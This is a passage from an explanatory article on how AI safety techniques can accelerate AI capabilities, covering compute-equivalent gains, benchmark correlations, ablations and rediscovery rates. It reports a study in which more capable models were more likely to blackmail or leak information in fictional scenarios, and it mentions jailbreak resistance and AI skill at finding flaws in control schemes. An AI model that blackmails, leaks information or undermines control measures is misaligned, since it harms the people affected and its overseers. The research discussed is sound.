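# Estimating after the fact how much AI safety techniques advanced AI capabilities

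## What capability externalities are and how they arise

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence does now or might do later. Some of this work also makes AI systems more capable, or leads to capable systems being built sooner. Researchers call this side effect a capability externality, after the economists' term for a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction. Its size matters to anyone who thinks that powerful AI carries serious risks, because a technique that lowers one risk while bringing on others sooner may do less good than it seems to, and could do harm on balance. Estimating the effect after the fact means working out how much a technique that people have already used increased AI capabilities, or how much sooner those capabilities arrived because of it.

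### The basic terms

Most of the systems at issue are language models, which companies build in stages. In pre-training, a developer trains a model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and the model acquires most of its knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training, on far less data, that shapes how the model behaves or fits it to a particular use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

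Much safety work happens after pre-training. Improvements in general-purpose AI also increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, according to the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026). So safety and capability work often use the same tools on the same model.

A safety technique is a method for making an AI system less likely to cause harm, or for helping people notice and limit the harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) sorts these methods into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting misuse and hidden behaviour), alignment (making the system itself less hazardous, for instance less dishonest) and systemic safety (reducing risks in the system's wider setting). People disagree about whether the researcher's motive should also count.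 One contributor to the forum discussion *Defining alignment research* thought it absurd that someone could read all of Chris Olah's work on the inner workings of neural networks and still not know whether Olah was an alignment researcher. For estimating side effects, what a method does is a better guide than why it was developed, because the motive doesn't change the method's effect on a model.

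General capabilities are broad abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, which researchers usually measure by performance across many benchmarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe them as accuracy on typical tasks, decision-making in typical environments and reasoning on typical problems. They specify "typical" because, under the no free lunch theorem, no method can beat the others across every task one could define.

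A capability externality is the effect of safety work on how capable AI systems are, or how soon capable systems arrive, beyond the safety effect the researchers intended.

Fine-tuning a language model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. After pre-training alone, a model continues text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions, as on an exam paper. Fine-tuning can train it to do what the user asked. This helps safety because a system that ignores instructions will also ignore the instruction to avoid harm. It also lets anyone who can type a request use the model's knowledge. OpenAI fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 in this way to produce InstructGPT. The company's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Richard Ngo (2026),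 in *What just happened?*, cites this result as evidence that alignment work advanced AI. However, raters can prefer a small model's answers even if it knows no more than the large one.

### Four routes from safety work to stronger or earlier AI

The simplest way a safety technique can produce a capability externality is by improving the model directly. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. Raising accuracy raises general capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. They have a similar worry about training on human preferences. People who rate answers to everyday tasks prefer smarter models, so the training rewards general ability along with good conduct. When someone presents such a gain as progress in safety, critics call it safetywashing,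 the subject of *Safetywashing* (2024).

Safety research also produces findings that other people can build on. A study of how a model works internally, or why it fails, may suggest a better design to someone else. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026), a forum post, gives the prompt "let's think step by step" as a cautionary example. The prompt looked like a harmless way to get better answers from existing models, but the post credits it with leading to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One reply treated the case as an exception, because capability researchers had told the respondent that training on a particular kind of task does not usually carry over very far at smaller scales. The example shows that a small finding can spread widely, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens with safety research. One respondent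 to *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey of specialists on research priorities, feared that work on forecasting new AI abilities would enable dual-use advances (ones that serve harmful ends as well as good ones) and so cancel its own safety benefit.

A technique can speed up AI progress without changing any benchmark score, by making a system marketable. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly under a reward model fitted to human preferences. Earlier chatbots often behaved offensively. RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite, which users, governments and the media welcomed, and the product's success helped to start a race that attracted enormous sums of money, which pays for the chips and staff behind the next model. Safety work still seems able to have this effect, since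 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that uncertainty about safety is "itself holding back adoption". If that is right, even a test that changes nothing inside a model could increase demand by reassuring buyers.

Safety work can also advance capabilities by drawing talented researchers to a project or by alerting others to what AI is about to do. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers a colleague arguing that WebGPT, a system that let GPT models browse the internet, would help safety because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the work, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo also says that OpenAI's scaling laws paper, on how performance improves with model size, data and computing power, did much to persuade academics that human-level AI was plausible.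 Dario Amodei led the push for larger models and had defended that push largely as a help to alignment research. These are one participant's recollections and judgements, and they are better evidence that safety work can advance capabilities in these ways than of how much it did.

### A better model and a faster field

Only direct improvement shows up in the scores of the model that received the technique. The effects of the other routes appear in later designs, revenue and hiring. A gain measured in a model therefore cannot be used as a measure of a change in the whole field's pace, or vice versa.

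The gain in a model is the difference in capability between a version with the technique and a version without it. A researcher can measure it quickly if both versions exist, and can state it in benchmark points or as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement without the technique. The change in pace is the time shift *t*₀ − *t*₁, where *t*₁ is when the field reaches some level of capability with the work and *t*₀ is when it would have reached that level without the work. Nobody can observe *t*₀, because the work was done.

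A technique can improve models by more than it speeds up the field. Suppose that the field's progress is equivalent to doubling training compute every six months, and that a safety team publishes a technique worth one doubling. Everyone adopts it at once, and models jump ahead by six months' worth of progress. If another team would have found the same technique four months later, no milestone arrives more than four months early. Milestones that the field reaches after the fourth month do not arrive early at all, unless the head start brought in money or ideas with lasting effects. The technique still improves each model by a full doubling throughout. If the laboratory had kept the technique to itself, its own models would have gained just as much, but the rest of the field would have hardly sped up.

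Some techniques change how fast AI capabilities advance as well as their current level. James Tillman (2026) writes that the adoption of test-time scaling, which lets a model use more computation while it works on an answer, has likely sped up the advance of general AI capabilities. The effect of a lasting change in rate grows over time, whereas a one-time gain stays the same size. Comparing two models on a single day cannot distinguish the two effects.

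A safety method could in principle make each model a little better while the work behind it delays the next one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and serving customers, with a reference split of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Extra compute for safety slows the frontier if it comes out of the capability research share, but has no such direct effect if it comes out of the customers' share. The split is an assumption of the model, so it doesn't show how large the slowdown is in practice.

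### Where the idea comes from

The concern is older than language models. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that nobody can reliably prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, that meant developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear ahead of biological weapons.

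People now often cite differential technological development as a reason for caution about AI, but Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help with the other threats. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) traces the term, though not the concept, to Bostrom's paper and notes that it has since attracted special interest in connection with synthetic biology and artificial superintelligence.

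In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the idea to individual research papers and introduced the term "capabilities externalities" for AI research. They imagine a researcher who starts with model A and wants a higher score on some measure of safety. Models B and C both reach the higher score, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C is more capable. B is the clearer improvement because C's greater intelligence can help or harm. According to the textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities*, a more capable language model is better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people.

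Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, the ability to flag inputs unlike those a model was trained for. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, more accurate models also tend to be better at anomaly detection, even when no one has worked on it. A method that moves a model along that trend produces safety gains that ordinary capability research would have produced anyway. Other methods improve anomaly detection beyond the trend without substantially raising accuracy. This is differential progress, which improves safety more than general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore asked researchers to report both numbers, and supplied a questionnaire for thinking through a paper's risks. They recommended improving the balance between safety and capabilities or, for the more cautious, avoiding general capability gains altogether.

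Their measure is best at detecting direct improvements. A method that made a chatbot acceptable to customers without changing its accuracy would pass the test, but this is the kind of method that worries Nielsen.

### Why researchers disagree about it

Some researchers consider this side effect a main drawback of safety work. Ngo holds that alignment researchers played such a major role in advancing the frontier over the past decade that the distinction between alignment and capability research "lost most of its meaning". He does not call the acceleration bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to make that judgement. Nielsen is less reserved. He thinks superintelligent systems are dangerous because of the power they would give to whoever or whatever wields it, so better control does not remove the danger, and alignment work makes commercial development "far more tractable".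 Someone who thinks loss of control is most of the problem can accept every fact in his account of RLHF and still value the technique much more than he does.

Others think the effect is small. The exchange under *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* concerns proposals to make AI better at philosophy and other skills that alignment research needs. The post objects that its opponents hold conflicting beliefs, namely that outsiders can easily improve such skills and that outsiders can add nothing to general capabilities because companies have already made the easy gains. A researcher who works on such datasets replied that the two beliefs are consistent if the skill is narrow enough. A speaker of Ainu, a rare language, could make models much better at Ainu while barely changing how well they argue about ethics in English. The same researcher was more worried about abilities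 that companies are not already training for, such as finding flaws in the schemes meant to keep AI under control, because a small outside effort could make a large difference there. Neither side settled the empirical question of how narrow philosophical skill is compared with Ainu.

Others regard some capability gains as useful to safety. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022) presents the argument that an AI system may need a good model of other minds before it can grasp what people want, and that researchers must wait for capabilities to reach that point. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets out Shanghai AI Laboratory's "AI-45° Law", which holds that capability and safety should ideally advance at the same rate, like a line at 45 degrees. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that safety research need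 not wait, because many safety problems can already be studied, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities without help from safety researchers.

Another version of the argument concerns timing. Ngo quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, as saying that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, meaning unused potential for progress that people could later release quickly. Progress would be slower for a while, then more abrupt once people realised they had been underestimating AI. Ngo finds this too convenient. He replies that things take time, and that work people do earlier lets them do more later.

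## Measuring how much a technique improved models

Arguments about overhang and timing depend on how much a technique improved models. Researchers have three main ways to estimate this. They convert a gain in score into an equivalent amount of training compute, check across many models how closely a safety score correlates with general capabilities, or remove the technique from training and measure how much the model's performance drops.

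### Converting a gain into training compute

A five-point gain on a mathematics test may represent more progress than a five-point gain on a reading test, or less. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore translated the gains from many techniques into a common unit. They chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, because general ability rises with it fairly predictably. Their method has four steps:

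1. Train a model without the technique, using compute *C*, and record its score *p*.
2. Train a model with the technique, also using compute *C*, and record its higher score *p\**.
3. Find *C′*, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach *p\**.
4. Report *C′*/*C*, the compute-equivalent gain.

A ratio of 1 means no gain. Ideally, all the models are trained as well as their compute allows, since a badly trained comparison model distorts it.

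The third step is the hard one, because training a series of larger models is expensive. Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers instead of running their own experiments. These papers rarely include a model without the technique that scores exactly *p\**, but they often include a much larger one that still scores lower. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Since GPT-3 scored lower, *C′* must be larger than GPT-3's compute, and the gain must be more than 20. Many published figures are lower bounds for this reason. However, the bound is reliable only if the two models are otherwise comparable, and Toolformer and GPT-3 come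 from different model families.

Where no such comparison existed, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *s* points, a technique that adds *d* points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(*d*/*s*). On one question-answering benchmark, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added 15 points for roughly ten times the compute. LATS, a program that makes a model explore many possible solutions and learn from failed ones, scored 39 points more than a simpler program. Its estimated gain is therefore 10^(39/15), or about 400, based on a line through two data points. The figure of about 8 for process-based feedback, which trains a checker on each step of a solution, also comes from a line of this kind.

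The formula can give a large ratio without a large improvement when extra compute barely raises the test score, because the ratio then mostly reflects how little compute helps. A technique that adds 10 points has a gain of 10 if tenfold compute also adds 10 points, but a gain of 100,000 if tenfold compute adds only 2. Davidson and colleagues got a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of mathematics fine-tuning and majority voting, and judged some of their estimates in that group implausibly high.

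A technique can also produce a large gain on one benchmark without improving the model generally. More pre-training tends to improve a model at almost everything, whereas a calculator improves only its arithmetic. Toolformer's figures range from more than 20 on some tasks to 1 on translation, even though it had a translation tool. InstructGPT's range from more than 3,900 for following instructions to no gain on many standard language tests. Researchers who introduce a technique also have a reason to report the benchmarks on which it does best, so published gains are probably biased upward.

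The ratio can also change with the size of the model. Chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out its reasoning, usually helps larger models more. Davidson and colleagues first estimated its gain at above 9 on several tests, using Google's PaLM models. But the largest PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and so inflated the estimated gain. Newer models gave much smaller gains. The ratio also leaves out the cost of running the model. Having a model write 100 solutions and a second model pick the best one improved results on a mathematics test as much as increasing training compute more than 26 times, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

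For a safety technique, the score in these four steps has to measure general capabilities. A compute-equivalent gain on a safety benchmark only measures how much scaling would produce the same safety score. If scaling alone would reach that score, there is reason to suspect that the benchmark measures capability.

### Checking whether a safety score follows capability

*Safetywashing* tested that suspicion on dozens of benchmarks and models. The researchers built a table with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (common sense). They rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, then found the table's first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ, where *B* is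 the rescaled table and *PC*₁ is the list of weights.

Finally, the researchers computed the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. They call this the capabilities correlation. It is 100% if the models rank in the same order on both and −100% if the orders are opposite. They also computed the Spearman correlation between training compute and each safety benchmark.

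The researchers analysed 27 base models, which had only been pre-trained, separately from 26 chat models, which had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The first component captured 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models, so one number describes most of the differences between models. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another for chat models. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

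The table gives the main results for chat models. Higher scores always mean safer models, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse on safety.

| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Ethical knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
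| Ethical conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Avoiding misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Robustness to tricky or altered text | ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
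| Robustness to tricky or altered text | AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Robustness to tricky or altered text | AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Human-written | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | TAP | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | GCG | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Lack of hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Lack of hazardous knowledge | WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
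| Lack of hazardous knowledge | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |

Common measures of alignment with human preferences at the time included MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in conversation, and Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models. A laboratory could raise its scores on both by training a larger model. On tests of adversarial robustness, more capable models coped better with misspelled or misleading text, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its own rules. Among image models, the correlation between capability and robustness was 97.9% for unusual natural photographs and −41.8% for images with tiny, deliberately chosen changes.

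The table omits calibration because the researchers compared it with accuracy instead of the capabilities score. Its correlation with accuracy can depend heavily on the formula used to measure calibration. Among chat models, the commonly used Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. If a model is right a fraction *a* of the time when it states confidence *c*, the Brier score amounts to the average of (*a* − *c*)² plus the average of *a*(1 − *a*). Only the first term measures whether confidence matches accuracy. The second shrinks as *a* approaches 1, so a model that knows more gets a better (lower) Brier score even if it judges its own knowledge no better.

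*Safetywashing* notes that the Brier score may still work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model. The same caution applies to the whole table, because a correlation across models does not show what any particular technique did. Larger models are trained on more biology text, so they contain more knowledge, both hazardous and useful. That explains a strong negative correlation, but removing the hazardous knowledge from one model wouldn't necessarily lower its general capabilities much. Similarly, training a model to resist jailbreaks could make it more or less capable, whatever the correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability in other models. The method identifies safety scores that are poor evidence of progress in safety, but finding a technique's side effect still requires comparing the same model with and without it.

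Later work supports part of the original finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks in their main analysis. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with one another. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and general ability alone did not explain these two tendencies. The patterns held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

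Desai and colleagues also found that the format of a test was a better predictor than its subject of which benchmarks would agree. For instance, benchmarks that use a language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly even when they covered different subjects. In any study of this kind, some of the agreement between a safety score and a capabilities score could therefore come from a shared format.

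The choice of models also affects the result, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a study of safety tests for AI agents. One test, R-Judge, has a model read records of an agent's actions and identify the unsafe ones. Among the first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU score, but this fell to 0.16 with 20 models. Another R-Judge score, which also gives credit for catching unsafe records, still had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU among the 20 models. In a separate experiment, more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safe conduct was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40, although the difference could be due to chance.

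*Safetywashing* used only 26 chat models, so its strongest correlations are more trustworthy than those near its 40% cut-off. Those models are also old now. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a newer benchmark of human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Comparing two models from one company removes some differences between developers, but the two models still differ in far more than one technique.

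### Removing one technique at a time

Researchers can isolate a technique's effect with an ablation, in which they remove one component from a training recipe, train again, and measure the loss. The most thorough recent example tests ordinary training methods, but the same problems would arise with a safety technique.

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and varied one component at a time, such as the optimiser or how the network tracks word order. They measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a fixed error, and found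 that most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

Multiplying the separate gains implied that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word after another, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times. Combining results from separate removals can overestimate the total gain when components depend on one another, because removing one also reduces the benefit of the others, so some of that benefit is counted more than once. It can also underestimate the total when two techniques do the same job, because removing either one alone may show no loss.

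Scale made a bigger difference, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the part of a language model's error that training can remove falls as *C*^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as *C*^(−0.093) for transformers, where *C* is training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39. The ratio between the two grows as *C*^0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target error fell. Replacing the other modern components with older ones hardly changed the exponent, so the benefit of the modern ones stayed about the same at every size tested.

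Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 2023 compute budgets. They estimated that the change from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to divide credit in proportion to their logarithms. The first two changes, whose effects depend on scale, then account for 88% of the total.

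That percentage is more robust than the total, which is extrapolated over several orders of magnitude in compute from experiments on models with under 30 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives a total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, and the range widens if the curves can also shift at the sizes the team tested. The two changes still account for most of the progress across these cases. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a total of 6,930 for the same work, about twice the current figure, with the same factor of 2.6 for gains that don't depend on scale.

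The measured rate of improvement also depends on the model used for comparison, and different rates can be correct for the same models. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any size. Suppose developers train a new mixture-of-experts model every year with more compute than the last. Their algorithmic advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero.

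The useful baseline for a safety technique is the model the developer would have released without it, at the size that model would have had. Comparing a fine-tuned model with a raw pre-trained one credits the technique with any gains that simpler fine-tuning would also have produced. A test on a small model may also miss benefits that appear only in larger models.

This kind of ablation misses some effects of safety work. Gundlach and colleagues point out that instruction fine-tuning and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles, make models more useful without making pre-training more efficient. Such methods would therefore score zero on the paper's measure.

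### From compute to years of progress

A compute-equivalent gain can be converted into a length of time, which is easier to picture, using an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability is *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training compute, *k* measures how much compute helps, and *b* represents the quality of its algorithms.

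To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since each generation used the same recipe for every size. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given level of capability therefore fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *r* every year, a general gain of *G* equals ln *G* / ln *r* years of algorithmic progress. At the sixfold rate, a fivefold gain is ln 5 / ln 6 = 1.61 / 1.79, or about 0.9 years.

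The 0.9-year estimate is much less certain than it looks. Ho and colleagues used the three Llama generations to estimate the rate of improvement and got a range from none to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold a year, the same gain equals about five months of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a rate of 3.22-fold a year, based on the falling price of running open models, adjusted for better hardware. At that rate, the gain equals 1.4 years. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated an average of about 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023, which would make it 2.2 years. Ho and colleagues also assumed that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, but the LSTM experiments contradict this.

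Better algorithms are also only part of the field's progress. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the training compute of notable models. If compute grows that fast while algorithms improve sixfold a year, their combined effect grows about 25-fold a year, and the field makes a fivefold gain in about six months. Either figure describes how far ahead a model is of similar models without the technique, not how much sooner the field as a whole advanced.

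The conversion to years of progress does not work for narrow gains. Toolformer's factor of 20 on arithmetic would convert to ln 20 / ln 6, or about 1.7 years, and its factor of 1 on translation would convert to zero, but a calculator does not put a model 1.7 years ahead overall. The sixfold annual rate describes progress on a scale built from 38 benchmarks, so only a gain on that whole scale is in the same units. If a technique gives a factor of 20 on one of those benchmarks and no gain on the other 37, and every benchmark counts equally, the average logarithmic gain is ln 20 / 38. This corresponds to a general gain of a factor of about 1.08, or 16 days of progress.

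## Working out what would have happened without the work

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much a technique improved a model. To work out what difference the team behind the technique made, an analyst also has to estimate when someone else would have produced it and what people did with it before then.

### Time shift

The time shift is how much earlier something happened because of the work. It is often different for a technique than for a later milestone, such as the first model to reach a certain score. Suppose a team publishes a technique on 1 January that another team would otherwise have published on 1 September. The first team contributed only eight months of earlier use, plus whatever people built on the technique in that time, because the world would have had the technique from September anyway.

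To see what happens to milestones, we can measure capability in months of ordinary progress since January. Suppose the technique adds six months of progress, everyone adopts it at once, and nobody builds on it. With the work, the field jumps to level 6 in January and then climbs one level a month. Without it, the field climbs to level 8 by September and then jumps to level 14.

| Level of capability | Month reached with the work | Month reached without it | Time shift |
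|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 months |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 months |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 months |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 months |
| 14 | 8 | 8 | none |

The technique arrived eight months early, but no milestone arrives more than six months early. Under these assumptions, the largest possible shift is the smaller of the lead over the next inventor and the number of months of progress the technique is worth. Level 14 and the levels above it each arrive on the same date in both histories. The work would therefore seem neutral to someone who worries only about a dangerous level of capability far above today's, but not to someone who worries about the models in use this spring.

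### Evidence that others would have done it

The whole table depends on the September date, so the hard part is estimating replaceability, meaning how likely others were to produce the same result and how soon.

An earlier form of the idea shows that the ingredients were available. By itself, this is weak evidence that someone else would have developed the technique, since an idea can be published years before anyone makes it work. The likelihood depends mainly on how much effort it took to get from the early form to the version people adopted, and whether anyone else was putting in that effort.

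Simultaneous development of a method by separate teams is much better evidence, provided that they did not know of each other's work. Dated private records can establish this. For example, an AI laboratory's experiment logs could show that a second team had the method running before the first team published.

A technique has less effect on progress if a substitute works nearly as well, even if nobody else would have found the technique. If a new method is worth six months of progress and a simpler method that everyone already has is worth four, the new one adds two. An ablation measures this difference only if the researcher replaces the new method with the simpler one instead of just removing it.

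Commercial demand gives other teams a reason to look for the same technique. Demand before the work is better evidence than demand afterwards that another team would have found it, because a successful product attracts imitators who might never have entered the field without it.

If nobody else develops a technique after it is published, that is only weak evidence that nobody else would have discovered it, because people rarely spend years rediscovering what they can read. The US patent office once kept applications secret until it granted them, then began publishing them after 18 months. The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes research which found that later applications overlapping with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 percent after the change.

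### How often scientists duplicate one another

Historians and sociologists have collected many cases of simultaneous discovery, such as Newton's and Leibniz's calculus. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 in 1922, and Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). Merton argued that simultaneous discovery is the rule, and that discoveries with a single author are what John Hedley Brooke calls "forestalled multiples", which others would have made if the first discoverer had not. If he was right, others would have developed almost any AI safety technique without its original inventors.

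Lists of famous cases cannot show how common duplication is, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person was working on. Clancy gathered studies that start from a whole population of ideas, and these give much lower rates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63 percent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the chance per project was about 2.5 percent.

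Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their models in a shared database before publication, usually in confidence. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these deposits to find teams working on the same protein without relying on anyone's memory, and estimated that 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first involved only about 0.02 percent of patents.

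Clancy uses these figures to estimate the chance that an idea is rediscovered later. If an idea has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of occurring to someone else, the chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years is 0.98²⁰ to 0.97²⁰, or 67 to 54 percent. By this estimate, most ordinary papers would not be rediscovered in that time.

Important ideas attract more researchers. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and proteins with several discoverers earned more citations. As an illustration, Clancy supposes that an important idea might have a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered each year, which would cut the chance of it going 20 years without rediscovery to 12 percent.

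Even that rate is far below what people tend to assume about AI. For a technique to have an even chance of being rediscovered within eight months, the rediscovery rate must be about 65 percent a year, since 0.35 raised to the power 8/12 is roughly one half. At 10 percent a year, it would take more than six and a half years to reach an even chance. AI may well have the higher rate, because several rich companies are pursuing the same goals with similar tools. But anyone who says that a method would have appeared within months is claiming an exceptionally high rediscovery rate, and should be able to name the teams that were close.

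Research also diverges when scientific communities lose contact, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that if one group doesn't make a discovery, another soon will. During the First World War, the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike every year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Still, Clancy notes that renewed contact did not clearly transform mathematics, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important results.

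Clancy thinks the least replaceable discoveries are those "important in retrospect but not in prospect". Some safety techniques could fit that description. If a team develops a method to make a model behave better and only later discovers that customers will pay for it, competitors' later interest is poor evidence that anyone else would have developed it at the time.

### What the open-weight lag measures

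Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. The lag between the two kinds could serve as a rough estimate of replaceability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same scores as the leading open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. That lag alone does not show that a closed laboratory's inventions put it only three months ahead of what others would have done without it.

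The 93 days measure how fast developers catch up with a model that already exists. These developers know its level of performance is possible, can read whatever its makers publish, and may be able to train on its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to improve their own models. Without a leading model, developers would have had none of this help, so independent invention would probably have taken them longer.

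Moonshot has copied methods from others but has also developed its own. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that one of these, a new way of connecting a network's layers, matched the standard design in one comparison with 20 percent less training compute. A shortage of chips can also lengthen the lag, because a developer may understand a technique for months before it can train a large model with it, even if the technique was no harder to invent.

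The size of the lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, puts it at four months on average since January 2026 on a broad index of capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for cybersecurity. All these figures compare whole models, so none gives a date for any particular technique. They also leave out other closed laboratories, which are often the most likely second inventors.

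### Two ways to count a team's part

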